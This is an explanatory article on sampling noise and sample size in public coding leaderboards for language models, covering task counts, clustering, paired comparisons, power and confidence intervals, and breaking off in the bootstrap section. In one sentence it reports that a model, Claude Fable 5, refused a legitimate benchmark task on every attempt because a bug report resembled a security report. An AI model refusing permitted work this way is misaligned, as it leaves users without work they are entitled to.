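# Noise and Sample Size in Public Coding Benchmarks for Language Models

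## What a coding leaderboard counts

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a procedure for judging the answers. Researchers and companies give the same problems to many language models, score the code, and publish a leaderboard, a table that ranks the models from best to worst. Most benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred problems, and a model usually gets between one and five tries at each, so part of any gap between two models' scores is luck. The size of that part depends on what the score counts, which varies a good deal between benchmarks.

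Engineering teams use coding leaderboards to decide which model to pay for and whether a cheaper one would do. The Rails Foundation, which promotes the web framework Ruby on Rails, commissioned its own benchmark to help answer those questions, according to its *Agents on Rails* (2026). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes corporate buyers who could not choose between the top models because the models' scores on an older leaderboard were too close. AI companies also quote scores at product launches. Anthropic included its result on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, in the model card for Claude 4, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*. Programmers use leaderboards in arguments about which model is best. Dan Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, complains that people keep sending him leaderboards to "prove" that their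 favorite model beats everyone else's.

Some readers use leaderboards to choose a model for the programming language they work in. In July 2026, Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the Senior SWE-Bench benchmark at the data company Snorkel AI, told an audience that Elixir and Go programmers would currently do best with Claude models (Snorkel AI, *Senior SWE-Bench*, 2026). That advice is based on only part of a 100-problem set.

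### From prompt to score

A task is one problem together with the tests or scoring rule used to judge a solution. One task in DeepSWE, a benchmark from the startup Datacurve, is to add a new sorting feature to fd, a file-finding program written in Rust. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* describes each task as having an instruction for the model, a recipe for building the software environment, hidden tests, and a reference solution that the model never sees.

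A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and decides when it stops. The harness passes on the instruction, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. This loop continues until the model finishes or hits a limit. The whole process is one attempt, also called a run, trial, sample or submission. A script then extracts the model's changes as a patch and applies them to a clean copy of the project, where the hidden tests check what the program does, regardless of how the code is written. The test results determine whether the attempt passes or fails.

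DeepSWE repeats this four times for every task, so a model scores 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% on the fd problem. Its pass rate is the average over all 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, an attempt that runs out of time or exceeds the amount of text the model can handle counts as a failure, but attempts that fail because of an outage at the model's provider are excluded. The pass rate is usually called pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes, even though each model attempts every task four times. With 452 attempts in total, one lucky attempt raises the score by about 0.2 percentage points, and passing all four attempts at a task instead of none raises it by about 0.9.

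Each task affects the score far more on a smaller set. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports the first results of the Rails Foundation's benchmark, which gave eight models three attempts at each of 21 tasks. Claude Opus 5 came first with 58 passes out of 63, or 92%. Claude Fable 5 scored 90%, but it refused one task all three times, a bug report worded like a security report. Each task is worth 4.8 points, so solving that one would have raised Fable 5 to about 95% and put it first. Every model passed six of the tasks on every attempt, so only the other fifteen affected the ranking.

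A leaderboard score also depends on the harness a model runs in and on its effort level, a setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers. A gap between two rows may therefore not come from the models alone. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 reached 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and 78.2% in the one that the benchmark's team maintains. OpenAI reported 88.0% for the same model on the same version, and Anthropic measured about 81% with another harness, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). These scores for one model span nearly ten points. The effort level can matter even more. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in Kryukov and Petrov's study, scored 73% at its default level, around 86% one level up and 89% above that.

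### Pass/fail, graded and competitive scores

DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench score each attempt as one for a pass or zero for a fail. Graded benchmarks measure how good a solution is. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), the model has to make a slow program faster, and its score is its speedup divided by a human expert's. If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the model made it 1.2 times as fast, the score is 0.24.

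Graded scores help most when nearly every program passes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gave 16 combinations of model and harness one attempt each at 32 tasks. Of the 512 resulting programs, 472 were correct, so a pass/fail count would have distinguished poorly between the combinations. Only 346 were both correct and at least 1.25 times as fast as the original, and the size of the speedup separated the combinations more clearly. But running times vary from run to run and depend on the machine and the compiler. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which also measured each combination once per task, describes its speed figures as "indicative rather than statistically precise".

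Other graded benchmarks use a rubric, a list of qualities that a judge marks. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* runs each patch against ready-made tests. For new features, a second language model also writes tests to fit the submitted code. Two more models then compare the patch with an expert's version for style and economy. The benchmark converts these marks into a pass or fail, and a "tasteful" solution must pass six separate checks. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, solves 61.8% of tasks if only correctness counts and 39.3% if everything does. Since August, the Rails benchmark has instead used graded scores. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* describes a scale from 0.0 to 1.0, with zero for failing any required check and extra credit for optional ones.

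In a competitive benchmark, each model writes a program that plays a game against other models' programs. *CodeClash* (2025) runs such contests in several arenas. A benchmark can score the programs by percentile, which is the share of rival entries a program beats, or by Elo rating, which moves points from loser to winner after each game and moves more when the result is unexpected. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Both scores depend on which other programs have entered, so a few strong newcomers can lower the score of a program that hasn't changed.

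DuelLab's *About this benchmark* argues that this format is fast, since simulated games need no human or AI judge, and that a few prompts can give a strong signal, because writing code that plays abstract games well is a demanding test in itself. The speed makes the programs easy to compare. Ten thousand games between two models' programs settle which program plays better, but they don't show what either model would write if asked again. DuelLab publishes an uncertainty figure for each game but not for its overall table.

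### How big the benchmarks are

OpenAI's HumanEval, released in 2021, became a model for later benchmarks. It has 164 short Python functions, each with its own tests, and current models solve nearly all of them. SWE-bench Verified later used real bug reports from Python projects. According to SWE-bench, human annotators selected 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. It was the standard benchmark until OpenAI retired it in 2026. Some evaluations used fewer than 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* used 484 because 16 would not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

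SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks. Scale AI runs its leaderboard, and Morph's *Terminal Bench 2* reports that models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Aider Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages, taken from a teaching website. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model that fails an exercise sees the test errors and gets a second attempt, and that the score counts exercises solved on either attempt. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* is smaller and ranks twelve combinations of model and harness on 21 tasks for that web framework.

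Terminal-Bench has changed fastest. It had 80 tasks in May 2025 and 89 that November. A new set of 74 followed in July 2026, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports 66 after some were removed in August. Version 4.1 has since been released, but there should still be 66 tasks. Under the numbering rule that Terminal-Bench adopted with 4.0, a change in the second digit means that old attempts were regraded, not that there are new tasks.

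| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts per task | Categories | Interval published? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 | varies by tester | none, all Python | rarely | OpenAI's release |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | usually 1 | 12 Python projects | no | SWE-bench |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | scored as pass@1 | several languages | yes | Morph |
| Aider Polyglot | 225 | 1, with a second chance | 6 languages | no | Epoch AI |
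| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 5 | 7 domains in version 3.0 | yes, run-to-run | Snorkel AI |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | 4 | 5 languages | yes, run-to-run | Epoch AI |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 100, half of them private | 1 | languages, task types | no | Snorkel AI |
| Agents on Rails, August 2026 | 21 | 3 | none in the first rounds | no, but a written warning | Kryukov and Petrov |
| Next.js evaluations | 21 | 1 result counted | code generation, migration | no | Next.js |

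The categories column matters as much as the task counts. A category is a subset of tasks that an operator reports separately, such as one language or one type of task, and a cell is all of one model's attempts in one category. Aider Polyglot has 225 tasks in total but averages fewer than forty per language.

Percentages printed to one decimal place hide how coarse the counts are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, each model tries 66 tasks five times, for 330 attempts. The third, fourth and fifth places (58.2, 58.2 and 57.9%) correspond to 192, 192 and 191 passes, so one attempt separates fifth place from third. On Senior SWE-Bench, four models are tied at 34.7%, which isn't a whole number of tasks out of 100 but does match 33 out of 95, so a few tasks seem to have dropped out of the count.

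### Luck, bias and the margin of error

If a fair coin is tossed 20 times, the chance of exactly ten heads is less than one in five. About one series in four has seven or fewer heads, or thirteen or more. The difference between the observed share of heads and the true 50% is random error. It can go in either direction and tends to shrink with more tosses. Its typical size, called the standard error, is about 11 percentage points for 20 tosses and about one point for 2,000. If twelve fair coins are each tossed 20 times and ranked by their share of heads, there is about an even chance that the top coin shows at least 70% heads, even though all twelve coins are the same.

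If a coin lands heads 13 times in 20 tosses, one common method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82% for its true rate of heads. A fair coin's rate, 50%, is well inside that range. The 95% means that if the 20 tosses were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Unlike random noise, systematic error does not shrink with repetition. Suppose someone tallying tosses of a fair coin records every fifth tail as a head. The recorded share of heads settles at 60%, and further tosses only make the wrong answer look more exact. A faulty test or an impossible time limit has the same effect in a benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's harness rose by 12.1%, a gain that repeated runs of the old version would not have produced.

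Benchmark scores contain two kinds of random error. Run-to-run error arises because a model answers the same task differently on different attempts. Task-sampling error arises because the benchmark uses these 66 or 113 tasks rather than others that would have served as well. For example, a model that happens to be good at building sorting features scores higher if the set includes one. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only run-to-run error. The margins on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 table, mostly around three points either way, reflect run-to-run error, as does the interval reported with DeepSWE's results. Neither measures how the ranking might change on a fresh set of tasks.

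The Rails benchmark's operators treat uncertainty more carefully in their text than in their table. In a second report four days after the first, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ask readers to treat each score as 21 observations "with ±5 points of noise", not as 63 independent trials. The three attempts at each task tend to pass or fail together, because a model that misunderstands a bug report once will probably misunderstand it again.

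## How the number of tasks limits precision

The standard error of a Rails score depends heavily on whether the score counts as 21 observations or 63. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to calculate standard errors for language model evaluations, mostly using established methods from other sciences. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. A model has a true pass rate over the whole pool, and its benchmark score estimates that rate.

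### The standard error of a pass rate

Take a model with a true pass rate p that makes one attempt at each of n tasks. An attempt scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the mean score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the tasks are independent draws, averaging n scores divides the variance by n, so the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

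For a model that passes half its tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, on 100 tasks and 2.2 points on 500. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the margins are ±9.8 and ±4.4 points. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which fits poorly when there are only a few dozen tasks. For a model that passes 90% of its tasks, the standard errors drop to 3.0 and 1.3 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

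### What repeated attempts can remove

Suppose two models both pass 50% of the time. The first has an even chance on every task, while the second always passes half the tasks in the pool and always fails the rest. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks drawn from the pool, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. With a thousand attempts per task, the first model scores almost exactly 50%, whichever tasks the benchmark includes. The second model's score is the same as with one attempt, and it still depends on how many of the tasks it can do were included.

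Real models fall somewhere in between. Write pᵢ for a model's chance of passing task i. The task part of the variance is the variance of pᵢ across tasks, which equals the average of pᵢ² minus p². The run part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals p minus the average of pᵢ². Together they make p − p², the same p(1 − p) as before. If the model makes K attempts at each task, each task's average keeps the whole task part but only 1/K of the run part:

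variance of the score = (task part + run part/K)/n

More tasks shrink both parts, but however many attempts the model makes, the standard error never falls below √(task part/n).

How much repeated attempts help therefore depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between tasks and how much from randomness between runs. In Miller's example, a model's chances of solving each task are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so tasks contribute 1/12 and runs contribute 1/6. Four attempts per task then halve the total variance, and unlimited attempts cut it by two-thirds.

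In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found much less to gain from repeated runs on real code. They gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-puzzle website, and LeetCode's own judge marked the answers. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. For the median model, the task part made up 74% of the variance. The table applies both splits to a model with a 50% pass rate on 100 tasks.

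| Attempts per task | Standard error, Miller's example | Standard error, Zhou and colleagues' median split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Even unlimited attempts at each task would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the models at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, would have increased the part of the noise that comes from variation between runs. A benchmark with more tasks of medium difficulty would also have increased it.

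Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of run-to-run error. At temperature zero, a true/false question that a model used to get right 60% of the time is always answered correctly, and one it got right 40% of the time is always answered incorrectly. This removes the run-to-run variance, but in Miller's example the task-sampling variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run error dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling error at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

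### Why 21 tasks tried three times are not 63 observations

Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as a model's three attempts at one Rails task, a cluster. Suppose a cluster has m observations, each with variance v, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mv from the individual observations plus m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs, or mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. It equals 1 if the observations are uncorrelated and m if they are identical, in which case the cluster provides only as much information as one observation.

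For repeated attempts at a task, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured values from 0.59 to 0.95. Using their median of 0.74 for the Rails benchmark gives a design effect of about 2.5, so the 63 attempts give about as much precision as 25 independent ones. At an 80% pass rate, the standard error is then about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for 63 independent attempts.

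Kryukov and Petrov attach "±5 points of noise" to their scores. The formula gives that figure for 63 independent trials, although they tell readers not to assume the trials are independent. The figure is about right as a 95% range for run-to-run error alone, but it is much too small as a margin of error for predicting how well a model would do on other Rails tasks.

Treating all the attempts as independent can make an interval too narrow or too wide, depending on what it is meant to predict. Zhou and colleagues had 495 attempts per model on 99 problems. Pooling them gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting results on new problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as it should be for predicting a rerun on the same problems, because it included lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

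An easy fix is to average the attempts at each task first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of the n task averages. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) does this with three attempts at each of about 100 tasks. The correction can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 13 repeats on 36 tasks, or 468 pairs of results. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, so the 468 pairs gave about as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, and more repeats on the same tasks would hardly have improved precision.

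Different tasks can also form clusters. In reading tests, several questions often share a passage, and Miller found that the standard error on one such test was three times the naive one. Coding benchmarks take many tasks from the same project. According to *Pairing Matters* (2026), 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the web framework Django.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using public results from 129 submissions to that benchmark. In the median submission, ρ for tasks from the same project was only 0.034, but the design effect multiplies ρ by m − 1, and m can be large. An evaluator who runs 40 tasks from just two projects to save money gets about the precision of 26 tasks picked at random. Much of the lost precision is due to some projects having harder tasks than others.

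Variants of one template are far more alike. On a set of grade-school maths problems, Qiu found that the standard error for 100 problems rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates instead of 100. Sharing a source mattered little in OpenGameEval, a game-programming benchmark whose 84 tasks use only 11 game scenes. *OpenGameEval* (2026) reports essentially no correlation between tasks in the same scene, and allowing for the scenes raised the standard errors by only 6% on average. With so many possible layers, even "sample size" can be ambiguous, as Ted Sanders of OpenAI remarked in a comment quoted in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025).

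### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Leaderboard readers mostly want to know about the gap between two models. If the models had worked on separate sets of tasks, their variances would add up. The standard error of the gap would be √2 times that of a single score, or 7.1 points for two 50% models on 100 tasks. But the models share the tasks, and an easy set raises both scores. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each task and averages those differences. For any two quantities A and B,

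Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far they rise and fall together. Two models' luck on a given task is independent, so only their task parts can covary. Write aᵢ and bᵢ for the two models' chances of passing task i. With K attempts each, the variance of the gap is

(variance of aᵢ − bᵢ across tasks + run part of A/K + run part of B/K)/n

Taking the difference aᵢ − bᵢ cancels any difficulty that the models share. Pairing therefore removes most of the task-sampling error when the same tasks are hard for both models, and none of it when their strengths are unrelated. If one model tends to do well where the other does badly, the true error is larger than the unpaired formula gives. Pairing does not reduce run-to-run error.

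With one pass/fail attempt per task, only the tasks on which two models disagree affect the gap between their scores. When the scores are close, the standard error of the gap, counted in tasks, is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), typical neighbours in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified were one task apart but disagreed on 61. That gives a standard error of about 8 tasks, so a one-task lead is well within the noise, and a convincing lead would be about 15 tasks. If both entries passed 75% of the tasks, the unpaired formula would give a standard error of about 14 tasks, so pairing cuts the error by more than 40% here.

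Pairing helps less when the models have different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases. The task scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42, so pairing lowers the standard error of the gap between them by about a quarter if their scores are equally spread out. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by 40 points or more on eight tasks, and GPT-6 Astra was ahead by that much on six.

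### How far pairing and averaging go

Wang works through an example with two models that each pass about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The arithmetic is the same for any benchmark of that size. The last column shows the smallest gap between the two models' scores that is statistically significant at the 5% level, which is 1.96 standard errors.

| Method | Error that remains | Standard error of the gap | Significant gap |
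|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | task-sampling and run-to-run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | task-sampling | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | mostly run-to-run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | task-sampling that the models don't share | 1–2 | 2–4 |

With 164 tasks, a single score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, or 5.5 points. Wang's table rounds this up to 6 before doubling it, which gives 12 points instead of 11.

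The other rows follow from how a model's chance of success varies between tasks. Wang finds that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, fits the data well, with most tasks solved either nearly always or nearly never. For a model that solves 50% of tasks, this curve puts 0.125 of the variance in the task part and 0.125 in the run part. Averaging many attempts removes the run parts, and pairing removes the task parts if the models find the same tasks hard. Either one halves the variance, which lowers the standard error from 5.5 to 3.9 points. Using both would remove all the error if the models had identical chances on every task, but their chances differ, so 1 to 2 points remain.

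To see how far this holds elsewhere, Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results. With one attempt per task, the total standard error of a paired comparison was usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the same as for a single score. Readers can therefore estimate whether a published gap is significant without seeing the task-by-task results. For two models near 50% on 113 tasks, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so a gap must be about 9 points to be significant. The project's website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*, lists standard errors for individual benchmarks.

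Wang also found that run-to-run error usually exceeds task-sampling error in paired comparisons. On MATH-500, where each model answered each of 500 maths problems about 1,000 times, run-to-run error was typically more than twice as large. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two versions of one model trained from the same starting point. With one attempt per task, the difference between their scores was 1.7 standard errors, which was not statistically significant. Averaging over five successive stages of training raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

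This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that repeats help little, but they split the variance of one model's score, while Wang splits the variance of the gap between two models' scores, where much of the task part cancels. With Zhou and colleagues' median split, two 50% models have task parts that add up to 0.37 and run parts that add up to 0.13. If the correlation between the models' chances of success across tasks is above about 0.66, less than 0.13 of the task part remains after pairing, so run-to-run error is larger. Versions of one model easily exceed that correlation, but rival models as different as the two leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE may not. Wang also lists some exceptions, including low temperatures and a pair of SWE-bench entries that filtered one model's answers instead of generating new ones.

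### How many tasks a given gap needs

The gaps in Wang's table are thresholds for significance, and a benchmark needs more precision than that to find a real difference reliably. If the true gap between two models is exactly at the threshold, the measured gap falls short of it half the time. The chance of detecting a true gap is the benchmark's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in total. For an unpaired comparison with one attempt per task, a gap of δ therefore needs

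n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

tasks. Near a 50% pass rate this is about 3.92/δ². Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 390 tasks, 5 points takes 1,570, and 2 points takes 9,800. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing halves these numbers. SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks could then detect a gap of about 6 points with one attempt each, and DeepSWE's 113 a gap of about 13.

Miller gives a general version of the formula, which replaces 2p(1 − p) with the paired variance. Miller's example assumes that two models' task scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and that there is no run-to-run error. Miller concludes that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. However, a correlation of 0.5 gives a paired variance of 1/12, not the 1/9 Miller uses, so the correct number is 727, which is still more than most coding benchmarks have.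 The same mistake affects an example with 198 questions, where Miller finds that increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8, so averaging helps slightly more than Miller reports.

Power calculations from real results vary widely because some pairs of models disagree more often than others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares coding harnesses, puts the smallest detectable gap at 5.2 points on 447 tasks. On OpenGameEval's 84 tasks, it is 9.2 points for the median pair of models and ranges from 6.2 to 11.7. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) estimates 20.7 points on a set of 48 SWE-bench tasks.

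A small benchmark may be unable to detect a gap of any size between two models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reached this conclusion for a set of 45 hard tasks. The usual paired test treats each task on which the models disagree as a coin toss. One model wins five out of five by luck 6.25% of the time (counting both directions), which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, and six out of six 3.1% of the time. The smallest significant result is therefore six disagreements that all favour the same model, which is a gap of 6/n on n tasks, or 12.5 points on 48 tasks. On the 45 hard tasks, two harnesses disagreed so rarely that even a real difference would often produce fewer than six disagreements.

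### These tasks or tasks like them

Task-sampling error exists only if the benchmark's tasks represent a larger pool of tasks. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that sometimes they don't. Anyone who repeats a comparison on a published benchmark will use the same problems, so for that purpose their differences in difficulty aren't noise. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, every run scores exactly 50%, with no sampling error. Ye accepts that the larger pool is the right target when the problems do represent one.

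Wang thinks this is nearly always the case. Ignoring task-sampling error makes sense for a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions, but people usually care about the ability behind a benchmark score. Suppose model A gets 50 out of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, another 100 questions could easily put A ahead. Wang therefore calls Terminal-Bench's run-to-run error bars incorrect.

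A model that scores 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five attempts at each of 66 tasks, has a published margin of about ±3 points. If that is a 95% range, the variance between runs of the same task must be about 0.08. The total variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the score, or 0.24. That leaves about 0.17 for the variance between tasks. Including task-sampling error widens the margin to about ±10 points.

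The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to the summary in NIST's *New Report*. NIST lets evaluators choose either target, provided they say which one they mean. For most leaderboard readers it should be generalized accuracy, because someone choosing a model for work will not be giving it the benchmark's tasks.

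A harder objection to answer is that the imaginary pool may not resemble anyone's work. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of real use, and that the relevant use varies between users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own problems, which were the newest on the site. This doesn't justify going back to the narrower error bars, because if the tasks differ from a user's own, the uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The benchmark's results can't show how much larger.

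*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, 54 language models and 13 harnesses. The statistical model has separate terms for language models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark, or with a particular harness on that benchmark. Both effects can change a ranking, and adding more tasks of the same kind to the benchmark doesn't remove them.

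### Whether very hard tasks excuse small samples

Some of the best-known agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks. Wang suggests that people may accept this because the tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. If a model solved an important open problem, that single success would be informative because the chance of it was close to zero. But on a benchmark made of such problems, a model would nearly always fail every task, and the result would tell us little. Once models pass a fair share of the tasks, a pass is no longer so surprising, and the usual statistics apply.

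In each of Zero2Repo's 17 very large tasks, a model has to build a whole working software project from a specification. *Zero2Repo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 15, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14, and the weakest entry completed one. These results show that current models can build whole projects, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference between 15 and one. But 17 tasks are too few to show which of the top two models is better. Their results can differ on at most five tasks, so the paired test could not separate them, whichever tasks each one failed. Running the same model in a second harness also changed its score by as many as three tasks. The paper names the small number of tasks as its main limitation.

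Wang suggests getting more information out of each task in small, hard benchmarks. A coding benchmark usually records only a pass or a fail, even after hours of work. A human interviewer can learn a lot from a few difficult problems by looking at how the candidate solved them and whether the answer seems memorized.

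## Confidence intervals for a few dozen attempts

Most of the margins of error so far come from one formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well for a model that passes about half of several hundred tasks, but badly on 21 tasks or a category of seven, especially when the model passes nearly all of them.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

The usual interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, treats the results as independent. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve around the true value. And because nobody knows the true pass rate, the formula for the standard error uses the measured score p̂ in its place:

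p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Suppose a model passes 20 of 21 tasks, or 95.2%. The standard error is 4.6 points, so the interval runs from 86% to 104%. On any benchmark with at least 14 tasks, the interval for a model that fails one, two or three tasks goes past 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% does not correct the lower limit, which is also too high.

If a model passes all seven tasks in a category, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true pass rate of 80% would pass all seven about one time in five. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a set of 15 competition maths problems.

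An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 21 tasks about 34% of the time. When it does, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and misses the true rate, so overall coverage is about 66%.

Adding tasks doesn't raise coverage steadily. For the same model, the usual interval has about 95% coverage on 58 tasks and 80% on 59. If the model fails just one of 59 tasks, which is a common result, the interval starts slightly above its true pass rate of 95% and so misses it. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called this behaviour "chaotic" and warned against the textbook rules for when the usual interval is safe.

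### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but doesn't use the measured score to calculate the standard error. It includes every true pass rate θ that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured score:

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the limits:

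[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 passes in 21, this gives 77% to 99%. The lower limit is much lower than before because a model with a true rate of 77% has a standard error of about 9 points, twice the figure in the usual formula. The middle of the interval is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), where k is the number of passes. Since z² is nearly 4, this is almost the score the model would have with two extra passes and two extra failures, as Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The Agresti–Coull interval adds those four results and then applies the usual formula. It is easier to calculate, but for 20 in 21 its upper limit is still slightly above 100%.

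The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses no bell curve. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least this well:

Σ C(n, j) θʲ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of n. The upper limit is the pass rate at which the chance of getting this many passes or fewer is 2.5%. For seven passes in seven, the sum has only one term, θ⁷, so the lower limit is the seventh root of 0.025, or 59%, and the upper limit is 100%. If attempts are independent and have the same chance of passing, the exact interval has at least 95% coverage. Because the number of passes is always whole, coverage is usually higher than 95% and the interval is wider than necessary.

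A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes about the pass rate before seeing the results. Under a common prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After k passes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. For seven passes in seven tasks, that is 63% to 99.7%. This interval excludes 100% because it cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end. A 95% interval made up of the most probable rates would run from 69% to 100%.

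| Method | 20 passes in 21 | 7 passes in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 86–104% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 77–99% | 65–100% |
| Exact | 76–99.9% | 59–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 77–99% | 63–99.7% |
| Bootstrap | 86–100% | 100–100% |

Wilson's interval is a good default for a single pass rate. The exact interval suits a claim that needs a guarantee, such as a minimum pass rate in a contract. The Bayesian method can also answer questions that the other two can't, such as how likely it is that one model is better than another. If one model passes seven of seven tasks and another passes six of a different seven, uniform priors give a 77% probability that the first model is better.

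### Why the bootstrap fails when every attempt passes

The last row of the table comes from the bootstrap, which estimates the interval by simulation instead of a formula. A program draws n results at random from the n observed results, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score of this new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

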